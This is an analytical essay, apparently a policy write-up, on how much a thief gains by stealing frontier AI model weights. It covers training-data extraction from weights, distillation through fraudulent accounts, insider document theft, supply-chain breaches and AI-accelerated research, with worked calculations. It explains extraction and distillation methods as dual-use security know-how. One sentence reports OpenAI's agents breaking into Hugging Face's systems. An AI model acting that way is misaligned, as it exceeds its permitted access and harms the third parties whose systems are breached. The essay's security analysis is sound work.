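| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
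| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 50.3 |

The copy trained on extracted examples did about as well on most tests but much worse at following exact instructions, probably because few of the extracted examples involved that. The method also worked on a model trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers post-trained a model on 57,000 maths problems, extracted problems from it, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on 57,000 of those. The second model scored about as well as the first on four maths tests. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not directly train a model to repeat the questions.

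Barbero and colleagues warn that their method does not apply directly to closed models, because the developer's servers insert the markers and customers can't change them. A thief who runs the weights on its own machines controls the markers, as the researchers did. The thief could therefore recover a useful part of the victim's post-training data and use it to post-train its next base model.

The method has limits that matter more for a frontier model. It recovers some examples much better than others, and the researchers tried it only on small models with ordinary post-training. They also used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5, to clean up the results, though a thief could use the stolen model for that. They recovered questions and answers. For a maths problem, the answer can be enough for grading, because a program only has to compare two numbers. But a programming task of the kind Cursor used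 needs a working codebase and a set of tests, and the model may never have seen the tests.

Another route starts from the difference between two sets of weights. In Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, the researchers assumed that they had both a base model and its fine-tuned version but none of the fine-tuning data. They searched a large collection of public text for documents that would push the base model towards the finished one. In simplified form, they gave each document *d* a score:

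score(*d*) = step(*d*) · (final weights − base weights)

Here step(*d*) is the change that training on document *d* would make to the weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results. Suppose a model has two weights and fine-tuning moved them by (2, −1). A document that would move them by (0.1, −0.05) scores 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. One that would move them by (0.1, 0.2) scores 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so it doesn't help. The highest-scoring documents tend to be near-copies of each other, so the program picks documents one at a time so that together they would move the weights in the direction fine-tuning did.

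In one test, the researchers used the method to pick 1,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a model on them to sort news stories into four categories. The model was right 80% of the time, compared with 66% for one trained on random passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. With 14 categories, the gap was much wider, with 60% for the chosen passages and 88% for the real data. On a language task, the chosen texts also improved a small Llama model considerably. By the researchers' own measure, though, those texts resembled the true training data no more than random texts did, so the method finds a substitute for the data rather than recovering it.

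Extraction with the markers is the more useful of the two methods to a thief, because it is the only one that works with just the finished weights. The largest model in the experiments had only 3 billion weights.

### Learning from the model's answers

A thief can also ask the stolen model new questions and train another model on the answers. This is distillation, and it works better for someone who has the weights. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the stolen model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A customer usually sees only the word the model picked, and would have to repeat the question many times to learn the other two numbers. A thief can read all three straight from the calculation and train its own model, the student, to match them by making this error as small as possible:

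error = −(0.7 × ln s₁ + 0.2 × ln s₂ + 0.1 × ln s₃)

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the student's probabilities for the same words. If the student currently gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its error is about 0.89. The lowest possible value, 0.80, comes when its numbers equal the stolen model's. The thief gets this detail for every word, and nobody can close its account.

Developers without the weights have to work through customer accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on an industrial scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which is roughly 670 per account. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's breakdown:

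- DeepSeek had more than 150,000 exchanges, aimed at step-by-step reasoning.
- Moonshot had more than 3.4 million, aimed at reasoning by agents, tool use and coding.
- MiniMax had more than 13 million, aimed at coding agents and the coordination of tools.

Moonshot's total is about 65 times the number of examples the Stanford researchers used to turn LLaMA into a chatbot. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses and similar data, but it could not see what the companies did with the answers. It also sells the model and forbids such use, so it had an interest in making the problem look serious. OpenAI also complained, telling the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

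The argument over how much distillation achieves intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian report, says that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, including programming, and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable with an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. Moonshot denied this, according to Antena 3 CNN.

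The public evidence for this claim is thin. Kratsios gave no proof, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of American "watermarks" in Chinese models without explaining what they were. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a notable share. That fits distillation, but the internet also contains many conversations with Claude, and a model trained on them could pick up the name by accident. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some emphasised K3's technical innovations.

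According to the Bulgarian site Dir.bg, Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, told TechCrunch that Fable had been open to the public only since 1 July, and that nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI added that distillation matters less than it used to, because the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, which takes enormous computing power. Hancock's point is convincing against the claim that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable. But it does little to rule out the use of earlier Claude models, from which Moonshot had already taken millions of answers by February if Anthropic is right, or the use of Fable in a last round of post-training in early July.

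Transformer concluded that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from the ingenuity of Moonshot's developers. Either answer weakens the argument that the missing know-how protects the leader. If most of the ability came from distillation, Moonshot got much of what it needed through customer accounts, without stealing any weights. If it came from Moonshot's own engineers, American companies had no monopoly on the know-how. In the argument's favor, K3 did not catch the two leading models, and a student model trained only to match its teacher can't be expected to surpass it. A thief would get the most from distillation by using it to move the stolen model's abilities into a larger base model of its own, then continuing with reinforcement learning.

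### Stealing the documents

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he took thousands of pages about the company's AI data centres, including the design of its own chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them in one training run. He copied text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile he set up a company in China and told potential investors that it could reproduce Google's system.

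Ding did not need to break into anything, and Google did not find out until late 2023. He took infrastructure know-how, which, on this argument, a thief of weights would lack. There is no sign that his company built anything with it before his arrest in March 2024, so the case is better evidence that documents can be taken from a large, experienced company than that they are useful to whoever receives them. Some of the documents described hardware that only Google has, and a company would need a chip manufacturer to use them.

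Thieves can also target an AI developer's suppliers. Mercor, an American company, recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade training examples for AI developers. In the spring of 2026 it confirmed that it was one of many companies affected by a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source program for connecting software to AI models. Hackers claimed to have several terabytes of its data, and Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. Much of the data seems to have been about the specialists, and nobody has shown that a developer's training set leaked.

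The breach still worried AI developers because companies like Mercor work for several of them at once. A developer's instructions to the specialists show which skills it is trying to improve and what it counts as a good answer. These instructions amount to a written version of the grader, which the weights don't contain and which is among the things that extraction from the model is least likely to recover. A thief could steal the instructions from such a company without breaking into the developer's own network.

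### Hiring people who know

Companies can buy tacit knowledge that isn't in published papers by hiring the people who have it, as Google did with Shazeer and Microsoft did with most of Inflection's staff. Offers rose further in the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new "superintelligence" laboratory. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's executives replied that he was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers like that.

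Lawsuits from the same period show how hard it is to separate what people know from what they take with them. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model before leaving to join OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get the company's secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it, finding that it described what departing employees had done but did not adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI. Scale AI, a supplier of training data, sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former Scale employee had taken more than a hundred customer documents.

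These are competitors' allegations, written to make a former employee look bad, but they all concern files. California, where most leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and no court can order an engineer to forget which experiments failed. The law therefore gives more protection to the explicit knowledge that employees copy than to the tacit knowledge they leave with.

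A foreign government can't openly recruit a whole team from a frontier developer as Microsoft did, but people move between countries for their own reasons. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in the United States, according to a profile by Antena 3 CNN. His supervisor, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who once headed AI research at Apple, recalled that Yang turned down a job offer from a senior Apple executive because he wanted to start his own company. His career resembles the training abroad that Carrigan found in successful nuclear programmes, except that Yang learned openly and broke no rules.

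One returning researcher cannot bring a whole laboratory's experience, just as Fuchs could not bring the experience of the machinists at Los Alamos. Hiring a team and getting good models from it can also take years, as it did at Microsoft.

### How small are the secrets?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tried to list every way an algorithmic insight could leak and found 44, which they call attack vectors. Most come from RAND's earlier study of weights, including stolen passwords, software flaws, bribery and tampered equipment. Six are new, because an insight can be spoken, seen or remembered: drawing information out of staff in conversation, getting it from former employees, watching people from outside a building, watching them from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later reveals secrets.

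The experts consulted rated several routes as feasible even for the weakest attacker, a single person with a few days and up to $1,000. These include exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software, which is how attackers reached Mercor. The experts worried most about people, especially staff who accidentally reveal something in a talk or at a social event. These ratings are opinions, not counts of real thefts, but the Ding and Mercor cases fit them.

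The RAND study found that the most valuable secrets are not necessarily the bulkiest, so a defender cannot count on their size to protect them. Its example of the overheard phone call suggests the same. Dean (2025) tried to quantify this in *Security Forecast*, which supplements *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario of rapid AI progress. He assumed that the most useful discoveries a leading company makes in a month fit into 10 kilobytes of plain text, and counted a theft as successful if the thief got one kilobyte of them.

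10 kilobytes ≈ 1,700 words

1 kilobyte ≈ 170 words, or one long paragraph

The weights in his comparison take up two terabytes. He says that stealing the secrets needs around a million times less data, but his own figures give a larger ratio:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000 bytes = 2,000,000,000

To move the weights out within the two-month limit in Dean's definition, a thief would have to send nearly 400 kilobytes per second undetected. The thief could take the paragraph of secrets in one photograph of a screen. Dean also thought that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company had broad access to such secrets in early 2025 and could probably reproduce them from memory. He imagined a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get them.

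The 10-kilobyte figure is an assumption that nobody has checked by measurement, though it is plausible for some insights. Cursor's discovery that its 4-bit format needs exact division fits in one sentence, and would have saved another team several failed runs. But a list of such sentences is useful only to people who are doing the same work and have run into the same problems, or are about to. Practice tasks, graders and training code are much larger, so their size gives some protection to the part of the pipeline that a thief would find most tedious to rebuild.

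### Would the thief already have the documents?

Banerjee objected that whoever can steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's secrets too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly support this. They think a developer might reasonably guard its weights against leading state-backed hackers but its insights only against opportunistic professionals. A thief who got past the stronger protection could then easily get past the weaker one.

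The objection is weaker when the weights are stolen or leaked from somewhere other than the developer's own network. Mistral's model leaked through an early customer, and the Fireworks break-ins were at a hosting company. A thief who copied a closed model from an outside data centre would probably find the serving software with it, but nothing about how the developer trained it. Banerjee's assumption is therefore sound for a break-in at the developer's own research network but doubtful for one at a host or a customer.

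According to the RAND study, an insight is useful only to someone equipped to act on it. That limit hardly applies to a rival developer, which already has engineers and data and can improve both by extraction, distillation and hiring. No document or employee can supply chips, however. An American company's training recipe would not get DeepSeek the chips that Liang Wenfeng said it lacked, although a more efficient recipe would let it do more with those it had.

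A single haul of documents also goes out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for only a few weeks while others stay valuable for years. To keep pace, a thief would need a source that keeps reporting, as East Germany had in its informants. Dean assumed that between 0.5% and 1% of the employees with access would be leaking to the other side, taking the lower figure from the Manhattan Project. He expected companies to respond by cutting the number with access to about 200 and later 100. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being a spy, the chance that at least one of them is would be:

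200 people: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

100 people: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

On these assumptions, even a drastic cut leaves the company more likely than not to have a spy. A better defence might be to divide the secrets so that a spy could learn only one part of the recipe. The RAND study treats this as the main protection against a planted employee. But it would also slow the company's work, since researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and the specialists RAND consulted disagreed about whether the extra security was worth the delay.

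## Could a stolen model do its thief's research, and how long would the gain last?

The stolen model could also help the thief. Frontier models now write code, run experiments and trace faults in training runs, so a copy can do some of the work of the engineers the thief lacks. This is a more serious objection to the argument than leaks or hiring, because the argument assumes that a thief who takes the weights leaves the team's skills behind.

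Banerjee imagines OpenAI using an unreleased GPT-8 that makes its AI research five times faster. A thief could run a stolen copy in its own laboratory and get the same speed-up, which Banerjee thinks would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog the leader.

The example leaves out that OpenAI would still have GPT-8. The theft would remove one of OpenAI's advantages but would not put the thief ahead unless the thief used the model better or had more of something else research needs.

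### The theft of Agent-2

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe such a theft month by month in *AI 2027*, a scenario about two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Dean's security forecast supplements the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure research speed with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that a company makes as much progress in a week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier covers only progress from better methods, which they take to be about half of all AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power.

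In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI companies into one programme. By January 2027 OpenBrain is training Agent-2, which triples the company's pace of research. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments. It is weaker at judging which experiments are worth doing, about level with a scientist at the 25th percentile within OpenBrain.

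Chinese spies steal the weights in February. DeepCent's data centres hold a mixture of chips that don't work well together, so one of the first jobs for the stolen model is to fix the software that connects them. Within a month or so the data centres run almost as efficiently as the American ones. But in March OpenBrain makes two discoveries about how to train models and builds Agent-3, so the stolen model is soon a generation old.

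| | Around the theft | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCent's distance behind | About six months | Two months |
| OpenBrain's multiplier | 3 | 25 |
| DeepCent's multiplier | Not given | 10 |
| OpenBrain's computing power | Twice DeepCent's | Twice DeepCent's |

DeepCent has closed four of the six months, but by August it is advancing at half OpenBrain's pace, which Kokotajlo and colleagues put down mainly to its shortage of chips. Each month of delay also contains more research than it used to. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 1.5 to 3 over the year before the theft. In August DeepCent is where OpenBrain was in June, so OpenBrain's multiplier must have gone from about 10 to 25 in those two months. In months of research at the old, unassisted speed, DeepCent's distance behind was:

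Around the theft: 6 months × 1.5 to 3 = 9 to 18

In August: 2 months × 10 to 25 = 20 to 50

By this measure the thief is further behind than when it started, though it would presumably be much further behind without Agent-2.

Besides the stolen weights, DeepCent has China's best AI researchers, about 40% of the country's AI computing power, and a spy who keeps relaying OpenBrain's secrets until August. The scenario is therefore about what a well-equipped rival could do with stolen weights, and even this rival does not catch up. All the figures are guesses that Kokotajlo and colleagues made in April 2025. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

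### How much AI research did models do in 2026?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it with no person involved. At AL3 the model does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

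According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work covered by Anthropic's index in August, up from less than 1% in February. Soni dates the 1% figure to March, which would make the rise quicker. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Outsiders can't check the index because Anthropic based it on internal records such as Slack messages.

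An index of who does the work doesn't measure how fast the work goes. Anthropic was more cautious about speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in a risk assessment that August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace of that research. That puts Anthropic's speedup somewhere near the one from Agent-1, the model before Agent-2 in the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought a Chinese theft of Agent-1 in early 2026 would speed up China's research by nearly 50%.

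Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reached a higher figure. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that each line was as good as before, tried several standard economic models, and found in all of them that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and nobody else had checked the mathematics.

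The two estimates could both be right, because a researcher's output is only one of the things that progress needs. As an illustration, suppose a researcher's output depends on code and on other work, such as choosing experiments, and that code has a weight of one third. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by

8^(1/3) = 2

Now suppose that progress depends equally on researchers' output and on the computing power for experiments. Doubling only the first speeds up progress by

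2^(1/2) ≈ 1.4

These weights are invented, but they show how eight times as much code could turn into a research speed-up of less than half.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents did about three eight-hour days of work for every one that humans did.

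Even among the tasks that agents completed successfully, over half of those that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. OpenAI chose the measures and wants credit for reaching its goal, so its admission that people still had a role is more convincing than its account of the acceleration.

Models do better on tests of open-ended research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that on one open-ended problem in AI safety, agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. This is impressive, but agents are well suited to problems with a score, because they can try many ideas and keep whatever raises it. They would have no such score to guide them in choosing which problem to work on.

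The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an attempt to test that kind of judgement. Anthropic looked at 129 cases in which people had taken a detour in their research, and Claude proposed a better next step in 64% of them. People had gone wrong in all of these cases, so their decisions were easier to improve on than ordinary ones. The result still suggests that models are acquiring some of the research taste that the scenario gives Agent-2.

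None of this shows that a model can replace a research team. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives "20XX" as the year when agents will build and train models on their own. But a thief doesn't need full automation to benefit. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) similarly criticized an earlier Anthropic risk assessment for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also distrusted the staff surveys Anthropic had relied on, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

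A frontier model stolen in the summer of 2026 would therefore have done some of the work of the engineers a laboratory lacked, but it probably would not have doubled the laboratory's speed. The gain over what the laboratory already had would be smaller still, since Chinese developers have their own coding agents.

### What the thief would still have to supply

People are the first shortage. If models do four-fifths of the work almost instantly, the remaining fifth determines how fast research can go:

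1 ÷ 0.2 = 5

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a partial speed-up can achieve, and it gives exactly the fivefold acceleration of Banerjee's example. Now suppose the thief has the same model, but its staff are less experienced and take twice as long over the human part:

1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5

The thief gets only half the speed-up from the same weights. As models improve, a thief's pace depends more on the work that only people can do, and some of that work draws on the shared judgement that is hardest to steal. The Next Web reports that the slow step at Anthropic is now people reviewing the code that Claude writes. A thief who ran thousands of agents without experienced reviewers would have a lot of code and little idea which parts to trust.

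The thief would also lack the victim's records, but the stolen model should still be able to troubleshoot the thief's systems, because it can read the thief's own code and error messages, just as Agent-2 repairs DeepCent's data centres. OpenAI reports that its agents are especially good at troubleshooting its internal research systems. In 2026, attendance fell at the regular sessions where teams helped colleagues with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

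A thief who took only the weights would not get OpenBrain's records of past experiments. By June 2027 in the scenario, when OpenBrain's researchers suggest an idea, the AI often replies with a report showing that it tested the idea three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. Without those reports, a stolen copy of the model would have to repeat many of the failed experiments. It might have absorbed some of the company's practices, however, since Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that OpenBrain trains its models partly on its own code.

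Computing power is harder to replace than either. Research agents need chips to run on, and the experiments they design need more. Transformer estimated in July 2026 that OpenAI planned to use about eight times as much effective computing power to run its research intern as DeepSeek had in total. It did not explain its calculation, but the scale is plausible. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) quotes Altman saying he aims to run such systems on hundreds of thousands of chips. DeepSeek's boss said he could get only 16,000 from Huawei.

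A state could do better by pooling chips from many companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that this was roughly a third of the country's total. If the state gathered 40% of the resulting total of about two million, as in AI 2027, the programme would have about 800,000, enough to run agents on something like OpenAI's planned scale. But the programme would also need those chips to train new models and run experiments, and the companies that gave them up would lose the use of them.

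A shortage of chips seems to limit even the leading AI companies. In August OpenAI moved its strongest model, Astra, into higher-security research systems, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers quickly made up for about 85% of the fall by moving work to other models, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting. A thief with good agents and few chips would have even more ideas it could not test.

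### How a stolen lead shrinks

A short calculation shows how these advantages and shortages combine. The numbers are illustrations, not measurements.

Let the leader make one month of progress every month. When the theft happens, the thief is *G* months behind. It needs *d* months to put the stolen model to use. Without the theft, it would advance at a pace of *r* months of progress a month, and when building on the stolen model it advances at a pace of *s*. After *t* months its position, measured from the level of the stolen model, is:

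Without the theft: r·t − G

With the theft, from month *d* on: s·(t − d)

The gain from the theft is the second minus the first:

gain = G − s·d − (r − s)·t

Suppose the thief starts six months behind the leader and needs two months to get the stolen model working. On its own, the thief makes 0.8 months of progress a month, so it was slowly falling further behind before the theft. The table gives the thief's gain, in months of the leader's progress, for four values of *s*.

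| Pace on the stolen model, *s* | Gain at month 2 | Gain at month 6 | Gain at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 | None (gone by about month 11) |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.4 |

The gain at month 2 is the same in every row because the thief has not yet built anything on the stolen model. It equals G − r·d, so the thief's understanding of how the model was made affects it only by changing how long the set-up takes. If the set-up took four months, the initial gain would be 2.8.

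After that, the outcome depends on *s*. Missing know-how lowers *s*, because engineers work slowly on a model whose data, graders and history they don't know, while a model that can do research raises it. Cursor's two rounds of improvement on Kimi K2.5 suggest that outsiders can reach a fairly high *s* for a while, though Cursor started from a model well behind the frontier.

A thief in the first row has a reason to give up the stolen model by month 11, when its own line of models would have been just as good. It could switch back and lose nothing, but only if it had kept developing its own models. A thief that neglected its own research, as East Germany is said to have done, could end up worse off than if it had never stolen anything.

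The shortage of chips gives a rough idea of how low *s* might be. In AI 2027 DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power and half its pace in August. If pace always fell in proportion to computing power, a developer with an eighth of the leader's would have an *s* of about 0.13. If pace followed the square root of computing power instead, as it would if chips accounted for only half of progress, *s* would be

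√(1/8) ≈ 0.35

These values suggest that DeepSeek on its own would be close to the first row of the table or below it. Computing power would also limit *r*, since DeepSeek trains its own models on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a reason why *r* might stay fairly high anyway: developers short of chips have to economise, so they may take risks on new methods that a richer rival would avoid. Kimi K3's position just behind the two leading models in July 2026 is evidence that this can work, at least with whatever help Moonshot got from distillation.

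The formula also gives DeepCent's average pace in the scenario. Six months after the theft, DeepCent is two months behind, having spent one month on setup. It has therefore made four months of progress in five, an average *s* of 0.8. By August it is advancing at only half OpenBrain's pace, so it must have nearly kept up at first. That would fit a thief who benefits quickly from the stolen model, then falls back once the leader's newer models do more of the research.

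### When the stolen model speeds up the research

The table assumes that the theft changes only the thief's pace. Banerjee's example is different, because the model has made the leader faster too. Suppose the leader's pace has just risen from 1 to 5. The thief would have advanced at 0.8 without the model, and if it gets the full benefit it will advance at 0.8 × 5 = 4. After six months, in months of progress at the old speed:

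Leader: 5 × 6 = 30

Thief without the theft: 0.8 × 6 − 6 = −1.2, so it is 31.2 behind

Thief with the theft: 4 × (6 − 2) = 16, so it is 14 behind

The theft now gains the thief 17.2 months of progress in half a year, about four times as much as in the slower case. Banerjee is therefore right that a model like this is much more worth stealing. But the thief is still behind the leader, and the gap has grown from six months of progress at the old speed to 14. The leader now covers a 14-month gap in less than three months.

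If the thief's less experienced staff halve the speed-up, as in the calculation with Amdahl's law, the thief advances at a rate of 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 and ends up 22 months behind instead of 14. The missing know-how sets it back eight months, but the theft still leaves it 9.2 months better off than it would have been without the stolen model.

To overtake the developer, the thief needs an *s* above 1, which means advancing faster than the developer does. With *s* at 1.2 and two months of set-up, it would catch up a year after the theft. More chips could make it that fast, but the countries and companies most likely to steal a frontier model have fewer chips than the developer. The thief could also overtake if the developer slowed down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. A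 thief could ignore such precautions, at some risk of an accident of its own. A two-week pause would make little difference to these estimates, but a six-month pause would matter.

### Does the lead grow by itself?

So far this section has assumed that the leader's pace is fixed or jumps once. But if better AI makes AI research faster, and faster research makes better AI, the pace could keep rising, which people call recursive self-improvement. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which introduces a paper that two METR staff wrote with seven other economists, says that people define the term in very different ways and that this has caused a lot of confusion. The paper sets out simple models of how AI might accelerate its own development.

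The result in such models depends mainly on how much each improvement adds to the next. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 8%, then 6.4%, and so on. The gains shrink each round and total about 50%, because good ideas get harder to find faster than better AI speeds up the search. If a 10% improvement instead leads to 12%, then 14.4%, the gains grow without limit.

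*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses two loops that could drive the second kind of growth. In the technological loop, progress in one area of research speeds up others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to explosive growth within six years.

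Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more doubtful. It argues that friction builds up as developers add agents and chips, because the agents repeat each other's work and lose information. Progress would then be closer to linear than exponential. Anthropic's experience with code review fits this view better at present. But Davidson and colleagues' result is about what would happen after full automation of software research, which no company claims to have reached, so evidence of friction in 2026 does not refute it.

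Strong loops would make a theft worth more, since the victim's lead over anyone without the model would widen every month. They would also make the thief's remaining shortages matter more, because a developer with half the chips gets less out of each round and so has less to put into the next. Dean argues that an American lead of about six months would matter more once models speed up research, because the lead can compound. The economic loop may be weaker for a thief. Banerjee doubts that a state could profit from selling public access to a stolen model, and without customers it would have to pay for the next round out of its own budget.

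If the loops are weak, the stolen model would be a good engineering assistant that loses value as newer models appear, and the first table would be a better guide than Banerjee's example.

### Stealing again

A thief whose *s* is low can make up for it by stealing the next model as well. Suppose it steals a new frontier model every six months, takes two months to set each one up and advances at a pace of only 0.3 in between. Just after it starts using a model, it is two months behind the leader. Just before it can switch to the next, eight months after the earlier theft, it has made 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months of progress of its own and is

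8 − 1.8 = 6.2 months behind

Even with poor research of its own, the thief would therefore stay between about two and six months behind for as long as the thefts continued. With one theft a year, the gap would grow to 10.4 months, and the thief would do better to return to its own models before then. It could keep pace by theft alone only if it regularly stole new frontier models.

A thief may not be able to keep stealing newer models. In AI 2027, China's spies expect that they may succeed only once, because OpenBrain will detect the theft and tighten its security. They have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that they might not be able to steal. After the theft of Agent-2, OpenBrain closes most of the fast internet connections to its data centres, so that copying the much larger Agent-3 would take months. It also gets help from the military and the intelligence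 agencies.

Banerjee makes a similar point in a footnote but adds that an attacker may well have many chances, because security is hard. Both could be true of different thieves. A state that the victim catches at once may have only one good opportunity, but a theft that nobody notices gives the victim no reason to change anything. The scenario's protection also depends on frontier models continuing to get bigger. If developers make progress through more post-training instead, the files may stay small enough to steal the same way.

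A thief gains most from a single theft if it waits until it is far behind or until a model can do a great deal of research. While it waits, it goes without the earlier models, and the developer has time to improve its defences. A developer that can delay the first theft by a year therefore benefits even if it cannot prevent theft forever, provided its security improves faster than its models' ability to help a thief.

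### When free models are close behind

Anyone can use an open-weight model without stealing it. If such models are nearly as capable as the best closed one, a thief gains little by stealing the closed one. This is why Banerjee doubted that other states would pay $100 million for a stolen file.

Estimates of the distance vary. Banerjee took it to be a couple of months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in March 2026 the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3% on a ranking built from people's votes between pairs of answers, up from 0.5% in August 2024. On a scale where the leader had about 1,500 points, that is a difference of some 50 points, and by the usual formula for such ratings voters would prefer the closed model in

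1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−50/400)) ≈ 57%

of direct comparisons. This is a small lead, but votes on chatbot answers say little about which model would be better at research. GPT-5.5, which Kimi K3 beat on several benchmarks in July, had been on sale since at least May, so K3 was probably some months behind the best American models of its day.

Suppose the distance is four months and stays there. A thief without a good model of its own could always use the newest open-weight one, so in the formula *G* is 4 and *r* is 1, because the free models advance as fast as the leader does. With two months of set-up, the gain is:

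| Pace on the stolen model, *s* | Gain at month 2 | Gain at month 6 | Gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | None | About month 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | Month 12 |

A state would risk a diplomatic crisis for two months' advantage, and a less able thief would have lost most of that advantage before autumn. The state could still find the theft worthwhile for a single job that needed the best model for a few weeks, such as a search for security holes.

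The gain would last longer if the thief took a model that its developer hasn't released. The AI 2027 website's summary claims that the public is already months behind what companies have internally, and predicts that the gap will matter much more once AI automates AI research. If the internal model were three months ahead of the best public one, it would be seven months ahead of the free models, and the gain would last five months after two months of set-up.

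How long the gain lasts also depends on whether developers keep publishing their weights. Moonshot and DeepSeek give theirs away partly because they are not in the lead, and a company whose model did much of its own research might decide to keep the weights private. Transformer reported that the US government was considering sanctions on Chinese developers after K3 appeared. Sanctions could also make such models harder for companies elsewhere to use. A thief can't know how close the free models will be to the stolen one by the time it has the stolen one running.
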